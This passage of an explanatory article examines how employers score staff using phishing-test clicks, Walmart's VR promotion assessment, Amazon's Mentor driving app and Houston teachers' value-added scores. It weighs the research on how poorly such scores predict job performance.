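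Harder test emails increase the number of repeat clickers even if employees' behaviour hasn't got worse. If the firm replaces three of its ten tests with emails that fool 30% of people, about as many as the vacation message did in San Diego, the share of employees with at least three clicks rises from 7% to 20% (2,000 people).

The choice of email can also change one person's label. Suppose Hanna's insurer uses MetaCompliance's weights, she has 30 points because of overdue courses, and a click adds the full 11. If this month's email is about her Outlook password, her chance of clicking is about 2%, going by the San Diego average, so she will almost certainly keep her low-risk label. If it's about vacation, her chance is 31%, and a click would take her to 41 points, which is medium risk. If Piet gets the password email that month, the insurer may conclude that he is more careful than Hanna.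 Oklahoma's standard lists the Phish Scale, a method for rating how hard a fake email is to spot, among its references, but its penalties don't account for difficulty.

Click rates also vary with job and age. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, employees who used computers daily for one specialised program, such as staff in the company's branches, clicked most. People aged 18 and 19 were the most likely to click, and those in their fifties did worse than those in their twenties. A ranking by clicks would therefore tend to put branch staff and certain age groups near the bottom.

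Some recorded clicks come from email security software, which may open links to check them. In San Diego, the researchers had to remove clicks that came from Microsoft's systems. Colleagues also warn each other, so when an employer sends the same email to a whole department at once, people who read it later have an advantage. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study with more than 13,000 fake emails, randomly split staff into 30 groups partly to prevent this.

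### The security teams' reply

Security teams are right that some people click more than others. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied the logs of 17 phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one test, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. The researchers attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. However, their estimates of how much clicking on one test itself changes the chance of clicking on the next range from 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, so the share explained by lasting differences is quite uncertain. Those differences could include a high-pressure job as well as a careless temperament.

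The San Diego figures support the same conclusion. Employees there clicked just under once each on average. If they had all been equally likely to click, roughly 6% would have reached three clicks and 1% would have reached four. The actual shares were 9.8% and 3.5%. Luck could therefore account for much of the group with three clicks, but far less of the group with four. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study at an American healthcare system, where people who had failed at least five tests in two years kept failing more often than their coworkers, even after an intensive course.

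Security teams also need some basis for deciding who gets access to what. An administrator who can open every patient record and has clicked on five test emails in a year deserves attention before a receptionist who has clicked just as often but can see only a booking calendar. The team might give the administrator a hardware security key, remove access rights that the job doesn't require, or phone to ask what kind of email keeps causing trouble. Even if the clicks were bad luck, these steps take the administrator only a few minutes and make the account safer. Woodbury County takes the harsher step of suspending network access at the fourth failure, but restores it once the person has repeated the initial training.

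The case for dismissing employees who click, or lowering their bonuses, is much weaker. Four out of five people who clicked in Hydari and colleagues' data did not click on the next test, so a click is a poor predictor of whether a particular employee will click again. Dismissing repeat clickers would also leave most of the danger in place, since other employees click too and an attacker may need only one click. In San Diego, 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months, and the 3.5% who clicked four or more times made only about 15% of the clicks.

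Some staff can't avoid the risk by being more cautious, because their job requires them to open messages from strangers. A specialist at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, makes this point in ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests*, describing clicking on links as "an integral part of work". A claims handler who refused to open attachments would do well on phishing tests but leave many claims unpaid.

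Punishment can also make a real attack worse by discouraging employees from reporting it. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports could reveal a new phishing campaign within minutes of its launch, which gives the company time to block it. But an employee with two strikes who clicks on a real phishing link and realises it a moment later has a strong reason to say nothing. Crumbaugh expects people to report less when employers punish them. NCSC's *Phishing attacks*, a guide for organisations, warns of the same incentive to keep quiet and advises employers to count how many people report an email as well as how many click. Even KnowBe4, which sells the tests, opposes dismissal. In *Should Failing Phishing Tests Be A Fireable Offense?*, a post on the company's blog, Sjouwerman (2019) calls it potentially "extremely counterproductive".

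In both large trials, the employer had ruled out such penalties. UC San Diego Health assured staff that their results would not affect their employment, and the company that worked with Lain and colleagues promised the researchers not to use the data to assess performance. Employees who expect a penalty might click less, or they might be more likely to hide a click, and an employer that looks only at the click rate in its tests would have trouble telling which.

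## Walmart's headset assessment and the Amazon drivers' coaching app

Walmart and the contractors that deliver for Amazon both used training technology to assess people. Walmart had trained staff with virtual-reality (VR) headsets since 2017, and by 2019 it was also using a headset test to help choose managers. The Amazon contractors used Mentor, an app that its maker presented as a driving coach. Mentor assessed drivers throughout their ordinary shifts and gave each one a score.

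### What the headset recorded

Walmart first used headsets in 30 of its academies for training store staff, according to *Walmart uses virtual reality to test new store managers* (2019). The next year it began sending them to every US store. Walmart's *How VR is transforming the way we train associates* (2018) gives a target of more than 17,000 headsets by the end of that year. Employees used them to practise stocking shelves, running the machines that hand over online orders, and coping with Black Friday crowds.

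The promotion assessment simulated the job that candidates were applying for. In Chain Store Age's *Walmart creates real-world training scenarios with VR*, company spokesperson Michelle Malashock described four modules with multiple-choice answers. A would-be manager might have to find a product in a busy aisle, notice rubbish on a shelf, or decide which of several problems to deal with first. Nassauer and Cutter (2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Walmart Turns to VR to Pick Middle Managers* that other scenes involved an angry shopper and an underperforming worker.

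At that point only the answers counted, though the headset could also record movement and attention. Michael Casale, chief science officer of Strivr, which built the assessment, said the company and Walmart were moving towards using this data too. Strivr's *Using VR for skills assessment in the workplace* describes a model that combines answers with hand, head and eye movements. It is unclear whether Walmart ever scored candidates this way. If it did, candidates would have found their scores much harder to challenge, because they could explain why they would help a customer before clearing an aisle but could hardly explain why they looked at the left-hand shelf for two seconds.

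Malashock and Drew Holler, a senior vice-president, both said the assessment had no right or wrong answers. They may have meant that different answers pointed to different strengths. But an algorithm scored the answers, and anyone it rated weak on leadership had in effect answered some questions wrongly.

### How much the result counted

Hiring managers received a colour-coded report on each candidate's strengths and weaknesses, which might show weak leadership skills but strong knowledge of fresh produce. Holler said the report could help determine promotions or the need for more training. More than 10,000 workers had taken the assessment by mid-2019. One of them, David Arias, who had worked at Walmart for 12 years, became a team leader with a 10% pay rise.

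Walmart said the result had limited influence. Holler called it one of the "data points" and said the hiring director made the final decision. Beth Nagel, a human-resources manager in the Pittsburgh area, said the assessment was neither mandatory nor "a disqualifier". However, Nassauer and Cutter reported that in some cases it helped determine who got raises and who got demoted. They gave no example of a demotion, but Walmart was introducing a store structure with fewer managers, so an existing manager could plausibly have lost a post because of a poor report.

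Walmart's best argument was that everyone faced the same scenes. In an ordinary interview, one manager may ask about leadership and another may chat about football. Malashock called the assessment "a great way to reduce inherent bias" in a Washington Post story that the NZ Herald reprinted. But Malashock also said that it "validates other impressions", and Nagel said that it had "substantiated" what managers already saw in people. If the assessment nearly always agrees with managers, it can't remove much of their bias. An overlooked candidate benefits only when the headset result contradicts the manager and the manager defers to it. Walmart gave no figure for how often that happened.

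Walmart checked its assessment more than many employers do. Its managers rated the real-life performance of hundreds of candidates who had taken early versions, and the ratings helped verify the assessment's accuracy and build the first scoring algorithm. But an algorithm usually fits the people it was built on better than it fits newcomers, so a fair check needs a separate group. And if the managers' ratings were biased, the algorithm could reproduce the bias while looking neutral.

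Casale was more cautious about prediction in Strivr's *VR training data*, writing that predictive analytics from headset training "are in their infancy" because most companies don't yet measure employees' real-world performance. Andrew Gadomski of the analytics firm Aspen Analytics told the Wall Street Journal that people may show high potential because of their experience, opportunities and access to mentors, which a headset may not fully capture.

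Later accounts of Walmart's headsets focus on training. Ayreann Luedders, then head of Walmart's US academies, said in a talk published by the industry association XRA that close to 800,000 employees had viewed VR modules. *Walmart's Lessons in Scaling VR* (Boland, 2024) reports that by 2024 the programme used about 13,000 headsets and the company had moved away from its original single-supplier system. None of these accounts mentions the promotion assessment, and it is unclear whether Walmart still uses it.

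The newer system makes individual records easier to find. Employees log in on the headset, and ArborXR's *Walmart's Blueprint for Training 1M+ Employees in VR* (2024) explains that this links their training in several apps to their identity. Walmart's stated purpose is to improve training, such as by finding where learners get confused. But a manager comparing two candidates' training histories would have more to look at than in 2019.

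### How Mentor scored drivers

Most people who deliver parcels in Amazon-branded vans work for contractors, which Amazon calls delivery service partners. eDriving, which makes the Mentor app, introduces it in a guide for these drivers as "Your Personal Driving Coach". The app measures their driving, turns the measurements into a "predictive score", and assigns short interactive lessons.

The score came from five kinds of event: fast acceleration, severe braking, harsh cornering, speeding, and distraction by a phone or other device. It reflected average performance over the previous seven days. Mentor also logged seat-belt use and reversing but did not score them. The maximum was 850, and eDriving classed 800 or more as "great" and 500 to 599 as "poor", according to Peterson, in *Amazon is using an app to track and score delivery workers*.

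Managers could see daily, weekly and monthly reports on each driver, including which lessons the driver had viewed. Drivers could compare their scores with their coworkers'. Hanna's insurer took months to move from collecting records to displaying them and comparing people, but Mentor was designed to do all three. Amazon's bonus scheme attached a threshold and a consequence to the scores.

Vice's *Amazon Drivers Are Instructed to Drive Recklessly to Meet Delivery Quotas* reported in 2021 that Amazon paid contractors certain bonuses only if their drivers' scores averaged above 800. The contractors could keep the money or share it with drivers. One contractor told its staff that Amazon's "basic expectation" of a successful driver included a score of at least 800.

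Because the bonus depends on an average, one driver's low score can make a contractor miss it. If nine drivers score 803 and a tenth scores 770, the average is 799.7, and the contractor misses that month's bonus. It could respond by coaching the tenth driver, which is the app's purpose, or by looking for a replacement. Drivers and a contractor also told Vice that a company with a pattern of low scores might lose its Amazon routes.

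Some contractors also tried to protect the average by telling drivers to log out for part of their shifts. Amazon called this unacceptable and said that more than 90% of drivers finished early while following all safety procedures. After Vice asked for comment, at least one delivery station told drivers that it would stop using driving scores for bonuses.

It is harder to establish whether anyone lost a job over a score. Amazon had used productivity data to support some dismissals in its warehouses, and its indicators there later led to a fine in France. But none of the drivers Peterson interviewed said that contractors had fired people over Mentor scores. The guide does warn of termination, though for falsifying the vehicle inspection reports that drivers file through the same app.

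### A sliding phone and a yellow light

Drivers complained most about distraction events. A former driver in Buffalo told Vice about getting them "when I've never touched the phone", and others said the app logged a jostled phone as distracted driving. The app's rules largely explain these events, which the drivers saw as a glitch. According to eDriving's guide, any movement of the delivery device while the engine is on counts as distraction, and so does answering a call through Bluetooth. eDriving's list of common questions for Amazon drivers includes one about a device that slid across the seat, fell on the floor and triggered an event.

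This rule is tolerable for coaching. A loose phone is a hazard, and a driver who gets a false alert can simply fasten the phone properly. The same alert does more harm when money depends on the score. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weekly figure is the average of five daily scores. Lena, an invented driver, scores 820 on four days, but on the fifth her phone keeps slipping out of its cradle and she gets 700. Her average is 796, below the 800 her employer expects, although she drove equally well all week.

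Phone settings could also lower the score. The guide tells drivers which location and motion permissions to switch on and warns that any variation will "adversely affect your score" and may lead to further investigation. The app needs these settings to work, and a driver might change them to avoid monitoring. But a driver might also change them by tapping the wrong button in a pop-up, and the score could then fall for a reason unrelated to their braking.

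Even a correctly recorded event can be misleading. A driver in Denver described coming downhill in a heavy van as the light turned yellow and wondering whether to brake hard, which would lower the driver's score, or run the light. Braking was probably safer, so the app may have discouraged the better choice, and the driver felt less safe using it.

The route can also affect a driver's score. FICO (2024), the credit-scoring company behind Mentor's driving score, wrote that it would add data on weather, road conditions and traffic, which suggests that the score did not yet fully account for them. If so, a driver on steep, crowded streets would tend to score worse than an equally careful colleague on flat suburban roads.

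Not all drivers disliked the app. One in Fort Lauderdale said it sometimes recorded inaccurate "hits" but had made them a safer driver, because they now kept their phone in a cup holder and left it alone. Coaching should have this effect, and it didn't require a bonus or a comparison with anyone else.

Drivers who thought an event was wrong could select it in the app and send feedback. eDriving says on its general help pages that its support team reviews the trip and explains how the app recorded the event, but it doesn't promise to correct the score. The complaint goes to eDriving, a software supplier, but the contractor manages the driver and Amazon sets the terms of the contractor's bonus. eDriving's explanation may arrive after the contractor has worked out that week's pay.

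### Cameras in the vans

In 2021 Amazon began installing AI cameras in delivery vans, saying they would prevent accidents. The cameras have four lenses, covering the road, the driver and the sides of the van, and record "100% of the time", according to *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023). Vice reported that drivers had to consent to the collection of their biometric data or lose their jobs.

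A camera could settle some arguments about Mentor, since it can show whether a phone was in the driver's hand or on the floor. It also brings new behaviour under review. Royle quotes one driver who complained about having to pull over for a sip of coffee.

In 2021 some drivers had both the cameras and the Mentor app, and Amazon did not answer when Vice asked whether it would drop Mentor. The Amazon version was still in Apple's app store in January 2026, when it was updated, according to AppGoblin's *Mentor DSP by eDriving*. Its average rating was 1.22 stars out of five. It is unclear whether Amazon still requires contractors to use the app.

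### A test of the job and a ranking of drivers

Mentor initially seems to measure work more directly than Walmart's headset assessment, because it recorded real driving rather than answers about imaginary shop aisles. But Walmart based its assessment on tasks from the job and gave every candidate the same ones, which is the usual argument for work-sample tests. Candidates chose their answers from a list, however, which is closer to showing knowledge than to doing the work.

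Mentor scored drivers on different roads, in different vans and with different delivery loads. This hardly matters for feedback, because the app showed each event on a map. A driver could see that they had braked hard at a particular junction and decide whether to approach it more slowly next time. The differences matter much more when scores are used to rank drivers, because a ranking has to reflect how people drive and not where their employer sends them.

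Neither Walmart nor Amazon has published evidence that its scores predict performance on the job. Walmart could have reported how well headset scores predict later performance as a manager, among people whose results were not used to build the algorithm. Its published claim that VR raised test scores by 10% to 15% is about how well the training taught people, so it isn't evidence that the headset scores are predictive. Amazon could have reported whether contractors' drivers with low Mentor scores crash more often on comparable routes, and how many of the distraction events the app records are false. FICO refers to "real-world validations" of its driving score, but results from other fleets might not hold for van drivers who stop frequently to deliver parcels.

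In sales material for the Mentor app, Solera (2022) cites an eDriving analysis in which high-risk drivers improved their scores by 32% in as little as six months and reduced distraction by 59% over 15 months. Some of that improvement may be real. But if the analysis picked out drivers when their scores were unusually bad, many would have improved anyway, just as most people who click on one phishing test don't click on the next. Part of the fall in distraction could also come from drivers fastening their phones more firmly.

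## What training and engagement data predict about job performance

Neither Walmart nor Amazon has shown that its scores predict job performance. But researchers have measured the predictive validity of other training results for decades, by correlating them with people's later performance at work.

A correlation is easier to judge when converted into the chance of a correct guess. Suppose Hanna's insurer picks two claims handlers at random and guesses that the one with the higher score does the job better. If the correlation is r and both measures follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, with most people near the average), the guess is right with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This is 50% for a correlation of 0, 56% for 0.2 and 63% for 0.4.

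### What course results predict

*A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) combined 111 correlations from 34 studies. Job performance meant any measure taken on the job some time after the course, such as a rating, a work sample or a person's output. The table gives the average correlations and applies the formula above to each.

| Training result | Correlation with job performance | Number of correlations | Chance that the higher scorer does the job better |
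|---|---|---|---|
| How much trainees liked the course | 0.07 | 6 | 52% |
| How useful they thought it was | 0.18 | 3 | 56% |
| Knowledge at the end of the course | 0.11 | 16 | 54% |
| Knowledge some time later | 0.08 | 4 | 53% |
| Skill shown during training | 0.18 | 7 | 56% |

Whether people liked a course barely predicts their job performance, and it was even more weakly correlated with how much they learned (0.02). Arthur (2003) reached a similar conclusion about satisfaction ratings.

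More surprisingly, trainees' opinions of a course's usefulness predicted job performance better than tests of what they had learned. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees rating usefulness consider whether their job will give them a chance to use the new skills. Someone whose manager blocks new methods could learn a lot and still call the course useless. If so, the ratings can help improve training but are a poor way to compare employees, because they partly reflect the manager. The finding also rests on an average of only three correlations.

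Quiz scores may predict job performance poorly because a course covers only a small part of a job. Pairs of measures correlated 0.16 on average when both closely matched the course content, and 0.04 when one did not. Most of the measures that did not match were opinion questions, so this difference may partly reflect the finding about opinions.

Researchers call the use of trained skills at work "transfer". QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a research summary, distinguishes near transfer, to tasks very similar to those in the course, from far transfer, to different ones. A claims handler who practises on the insurer's own forms needs only near transfer, while one who takes a general course in critical thinking needs far transfer. *Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010), an analysis of 89 studies, describes research in which measurement is inconsistent and findings vary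 widely. An average such as 0.11 is therefore a rough guide to any particular course.

The figure for skill shown in training covers role plays and marks in practical classes as well as simulations. A simulator has the advantage of making people do a task rather than pick an answer. However, it mostly captures maximum performance, which is what people can do when they make a full effort for a short time. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with US Army research from the 1980s, in which soldiers did set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off the steps. Typical performance over months also depends on effort, so a bored expert may do well in the simulator and badly at work.

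### Where knowledge tests do well

Knowledge tests designed around a job are much more informative than those designed around a course. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), by the same team, recalculated the validity of common selection methods. Job-knowledge tests had an average correlation of 0.40 with overall job performance, just behind structured interviews (0.42), in which every candidate gets the same questions. Work samples, where candidates do part of the job, averaged 0.33. Results vary between workplaces, and the correlation for job-knowledge tests would be below 0.23 in about one setting in ten.

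Some of these figures are well below older ones that an employer may still come across, such as the 0.54 that a widely cited 1998 review gave for work samples. The difference comes mainly from a statistical correction. Employers see only the performance of people they hired, who differ less from each other than the applicants did, and this narrower range lowers the correlation. The 1998 review corrected for this, but Sackett and colleagues point out that researchers had routinely applied a large correction, suited to studies of applicants, to all their data. About 80% of the studies had tested existing employees and usually needed little correction.

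The 0.40 for job-knowledge tests and the 0.11 for course quizzes are not quite comparable, because Sackett's team also adjusted for unreliable measures of performance. The same adjustment would raise the quiz figure only to about 0.14, so most of the gap would remain. Differences in test content probably explain much of it. A job-knowledge test for claims handlers would cover the policy wording, signs of fraud and legal deadlines they deal with every week, while a quiz after a 20-minute module covers only that module. An insurer that wants to rely on the 0.40 would therefore have to build the broader test.

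### Completions, hours and logins

Sackett and colleagues list 25 predictors of job performance, but the list doesn't include course completions, time spent in training or login counts. The nearest substitutes predict little. Years of job experience, another measure of time put in, correlate only 0.07 with performance, and a recent security course made no detectable difference to clicks on phishing links in the San Diego trial.

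Slightly more evidence is available for engagement surveys, which ask staff about things like motivation and commitment. Alliger and colleagues found that trainees' opinions of a course, taken together, correlated 0.13 with later job performance, and they note that earlier research had found about the same correlation for job satisfaction. Engagement surveys cover more than satisfaction, so this is only a rough comparison. Employees who expect a promotion panel to see their answers will also tend to give answers that help them, which would probably weaken even this small correlation.

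Training and engagement records may still predict job performance despite the lack of evidence, and a large employer could test whether they do. Questionnaires about people's backgrounds are an encouraging precedent. They reached an average validity of 0.38 when their designers weighted each answer by how well it had forecast performance, compared with 0.22 when designers chose the weights by reasoning.

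Hanna's insurer could treat its training records in the same way, using some employees' data to work out the weights and other employees' data to check them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need training records and performance data for about 780 employees, ideally all in the same job. Accenture, Amazon and Walmart have enough staff to do this, but most employers don't.

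### Dismissing the bottom tenth

A weak correlation can be somewhat useful across a large group, but it is a bad basis for singling out individuals. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees in the same job, and their training scores correlate 0.2 with performance, slightly better than any of the course results in the table above. The company dismisses the 100 employees with the lowest scores.

If scores follow a bell curve, employees in the lowest tenth score on average 1.75 standard deviations (a measure of spread) below the mean. With a correlation of 0.2 between scores and performance, these low scorers' performance is on average only 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations below the mean. It also varies nearly as much as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²) = 0.98. The weakest tenth of performers are at least 1.28 below the mean, which is 0.93 below the low scorers' average.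 About 17% of the low scorers are in that weakest tenth.

A lottery would have managed 10%. The table gives results from the exact calculation.

| Correlation of score with performance | Of 100 people dismissed, in the weakest tenth of performers | Better than the median performer | In the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.11 (end-of-course knowledge) | 14 | 42 | 7 |
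| 0.2 | 17 | 36 | 5 |
| 0.4 (job-knowledge test) | 27 | 23 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the company dismisses 83 people who are not among its weakest performers, including five of its best, and keeps 83 who are among the weakest. Likewise, if it promoted the 100 people with the highest scores, about 17 would be among its 100 best performers.

These figures are based on the assumptions that scores and performance both follow a bell curve and that the link between them is equally strong for high and low scorers. Completion rates often look nothing like a bell curve, because many people finish every course. If 95% of staff tie at 100%, the company can't identify a bottom tenth without a tie-break, such as login days. The link might also be stronger at the very bottom, since someone who has opened no course all year may be neglecting other work too. In that case, the cut-off would predict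 performance better than the table suggests. It would probably predict less well once staff learned about it and started clicking through courses to stay above it.

Employers accept weak predictors when they hire, and with good reason. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to statistical software, describes tables from 1939 that give the share of new hires who will succeed. If half of all applicants would do well anyway, and an employer takes the top fifth on a test with a validity of 0.35, about 70% of its hires will do well, which is a large gain for a weak predictor. But employers have often never seen applicants work. When an employer considers dismissing someone, it usually has months or years of that person's work to look at, and a training score adds little to that.

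### Managers' ratings as the alternative

The usual defense of training scores is that someone has to judge employees' work, and managers judge it unreliably. Tursunbayeva, Pagliari and colleagues, in *The ethics of people analytics*, say that performance management and promotion rely on training compliance, targets and managers' subjective ratings. A training score should therefore be compared with the flawed ratings an employer would otherwise use.

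Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of 0.61 for measures of overall performance in non-managerial jobs and 0.46 in managerial jobs. The reliability of ratings is roughly the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. If two supervisors each listed the weakest tenth of a non-managerial workforce, only about 40% of the names on one list would be on the other, compared with about 30% for managers.

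Even so, supervisors' ratings identify weak performers much better than training scores do. If supervisors' errors are independent of each other, a rating's correlation with true performance is the square root of its reliability, which gives 0.78 for non-managers and 0.68 for managers. About 54% of non-managers and 45% of managers rated in the bottom tenth would then be among the weakest tenth of performers, compared with 17% of people in the bottom tenth on a training score that has a correlation of 0.2 with performance.

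This calculation can overstate the reliability of managers' ratings, because managers can share a prejudice. If two managers underrate people who work from home, their ratings will agree, and their shared mistake will count as reliability. Employees who are underrated in this way may want to cite their training records, but that doesn't mean every employee needs a score.

Adding the training score to one supervisor's rating also improves the prediction very little. On the same assumptions, the best combination of the two would raise the correlation with a manager's true performance from 0.68 to 0.69. Averaging the ratings of two supervisors would raise it to 0.79. An employer worried about unreliable ratings would do much better to get a second rating from someone who knows the work.

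### Effects on performance and stress

Employers may also hope that people work harder when they know they are being measured. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an early version of research by Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.05 with overall performance, too small to distinguish from zero, 0.11 with how well people did their core tasks, and 0.19 with stress.

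Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, used 70 samples and found no link between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitored employees were slightly more stressed (0.11) and slightly less satisfied (−0.10). They were also a little more likely to engage in counterproductive behaviour (0.09), such as wasting the employer's resources, which monitoring is often meant to prevent. One possible explanation is that employees see monitoring as a sign of distrust and behave worse in return. All these effects are small, but the two teams agree that stress goes up, while the evidence for better performance is weak.

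The effects of monitoring may depend on its purpose, which matters when an employer starts scoring people with data it collected to help them learn. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring for appraisal was associated with worse employee attitudes (−0.20), and monitoring for development with better ones (0.20). The second figure comes from only three samples with 651 people, and the true value could well be negative. None of the studies of monitoring for development measured stress, so the idea that collecting data for coaching is less stressful is a guess. Monitoring without any stated purpose did not improve performance.

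The first of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye?* found that call quality in call centres was better when less time passed between electronic assessments. But those assessments covered the calls themselves, which are the employees' job. A claims handler who logs in to a training site more often because log-ins are counted may not handle claims any better.

Much of the research also takes place in conditions unlike those of ordinary jobs. Siegel and colleagues mention an experiment in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. They think laboratory studies like this probably underestimate how strongly monitoring is related to stress, satisfaction and performance in real workplaces.

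### How common automated scoring is

Survey estimates of how many employers use software to manage people vary widely. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was 40%. Evaluation tools were less common in Europe, at 35%, and included leaderboards and automatic rewards or sanctions.

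Workers report much less of this. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They found that 12% of workers were automatically ranked against colleagues, ranging from 4% in Greece to 18% in Portugal. They also found that 13% received automatic points or prizes, and some of these workers were probably also ranked. For 7%, shifts could be cancelled if their rating fell too low.

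Both sets of figures can be right. A firm counts as a user in the OECD survey if it has just one of 15 listed tools, including tools that only record working time, and that tool may affect only some of its staff. The Joint Research Centre separated monitoring from management and asked workers about their own experience. A study for the European Commission, reported by Desmarais (2025), gives an estimate in between: a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made. The OECD's list has no item specifically about training records, so its figures don't show how often firms turn those records into scores.

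In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use the tools said the tools improved their decisions, mostly by giving them more information and letting them decide faster. But nearly two thirds had at least one concern. The most common was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision (28%), followed by difficulty in following the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health (27% each). American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are opinions, and managers may not notice their own bias or the software's.

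About 9% of EU workers have jobs that combine digital monitoring of their activity with automated evaluation, most often in finance and insurance. A Joint Research Centre study by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no significant harm to working conditions in this group. But conditions were clearly worse for the 2% of workers who faced every form of monitoring and algorithmic management at once.

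### Who has time to train

An employee's training score also depends on how much time and equipment they have for training. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, half of workers with little education used either no digital tools at work or only a mobile device, compared with fewer than one in ten of the highly educated. More than a third of white-collar workers used AI tools at work, but only 6% of people in elementary occupations, such as cleaning, did. If a company counts AI logins toward promotion in every department, cleaners will be at a large disadvantage to analysts.

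Counting total training hours puts part-time staff at a disadvantage. Hanna works 24 hours a week and Piet works 40. If both spend 5% of their time on training, after 20 weeks she has 24 hours on her record and he has 40. To match him, she would have to spend more than 8% of her paid time on courses or do the extra 16 hours at home. Dividing by hours worked makes this comparison fair, but it doesn't help when everyone has to take the same courses. If the 20 modules take 20 hours in all, they use 4.2% of Hanna's working time over the period and 2.5% of Piet's, leaving her proportionally less time for claims.

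Carers are at a disadvantage when colleagues finish optional courses in the evening. Someone who has to collect a child at five may learn just as quickly but have no free time to show it. A nurse on night shifts may miss every live session because the trainers work office hours, and she can't leave a ward to watch a video. Employees returning from parental or sick leave may lack the months of records their colleagues have.

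The training software itself can be an obstacle for some disabled employees. A drag-and-drop exercise may not work with a screen reader, the program that reads a page aloud to a blind user, and a VR headset can make some people too dizzy to continue. Time records are especially hard to interpret. An employee with dyslexia who spends 40 minutes on a 20-minute module could look unusually keen if the employer rewards time spent, or unusually slow if it rewards speed, but neither impression has much to do with how well the person works.

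Better tests still produce unequal results. Sackett and colleagues report that White Americans score higher on average than Black Americans, by 0.54 standard deviations on job-knowledge tests and 0.67 on work samples. If an employer set the pass mark of a job-knowledge test so that half of White candidates passed, only about 29% of Black candidates would. An advantage of job-knowledge tests is that people can improve by studying, but this helps only those who get time to study, so an employer could give everyone the same paid hours to prepare. It could also rely more on structured interviews, which have a slightly higher average validity than job-knowledge tests and a difference of only 0.23 standard deviations, although how well they work varies considerably between employers.

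## Houston teachers and the American law on employee scores

In 2017 a federal judge in Texas considered whether the Houston Independent School District, a public employer, could dismiss teachers over a score that neither they nor the district could check. The district rated teachers partly by their pupils' results in standardised tests, so it was using pupils' learning data to score employees. The scores had far more research behind them than Hanna's amber label or Accenture's login counts.

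### How pupils' tests became a teacher's score

Value-added scoring is meant to separate a teacher's effect on pupils' results from other influences. A good teacher may have a class that started far behind, so the method measures progress instead of final marks. According to the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014), a typical model predicts pupils' scores from their earlier scores and sometimes other background information. A teacher whose pupils do better than similar pupils elsewhere gets a high score.

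Houston licensed a model called EVAAS from the software company SAS and used it from the 2011–12 school year. Suppose the test scores of a teacher's pupils grew by 3 points less than the state average, giving the teacher a raw score of −3. The software divides this by its standard error, which measures how far off the estimate could be by chance. If the standard error is 2, the teacher's index is −1.5, which is in the "below" category. An index under −2 is in "well below", the lowest of the five categories.

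Because of this division, two teachers with the same raw score can get different labels. If a colleague teaches 50 pupils who also fall 3 points short, the standard error shrinks to about 1.4 and the index is −2.1, or "well below". The estimate for the colleague is more precise because it uses more data, but the model estimates that both teachers are equally effective.

In 2012 the Houston school district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The district also set a target of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met that target. It fell far short, with between 20% and 25% of these teachers leaving in each of the next few years for which the court had figures.

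The number of teachers who lost their jobs because of the scores alone is less clear. The union's president identified 12 members whose contracts the district had sought to end for this reason between 2012 and 2014. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without formal termination proceedings. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers it had proposed to remove for poor performance and a lack of pupil progress. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, puts the number of terminations at 221 in a single year, but Ravitch is a critic of these scores and the court's opinion doesn't give that figure.

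Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014 and 30% the year after. The union said the district also pushed supervisors to bring their ratings of classroom teaching into line with the value-added scores. The district denied this, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. Classroom teaching counted for another 50% in 2014–15, so if the union was right, the score could have influenced 80% of the appraisal, and supervisors' ratings would have been useless as a check on it.

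### How good were the scores?

The American Statistical Association reported that, in most studies, teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' test scores. Family background, poverty, the curriculum and other influences outside a teacher's control account for most of the rest. The association warned that this small share doesn't mean teachers have little effect on pupils, because it reflects only the differences between teachers.

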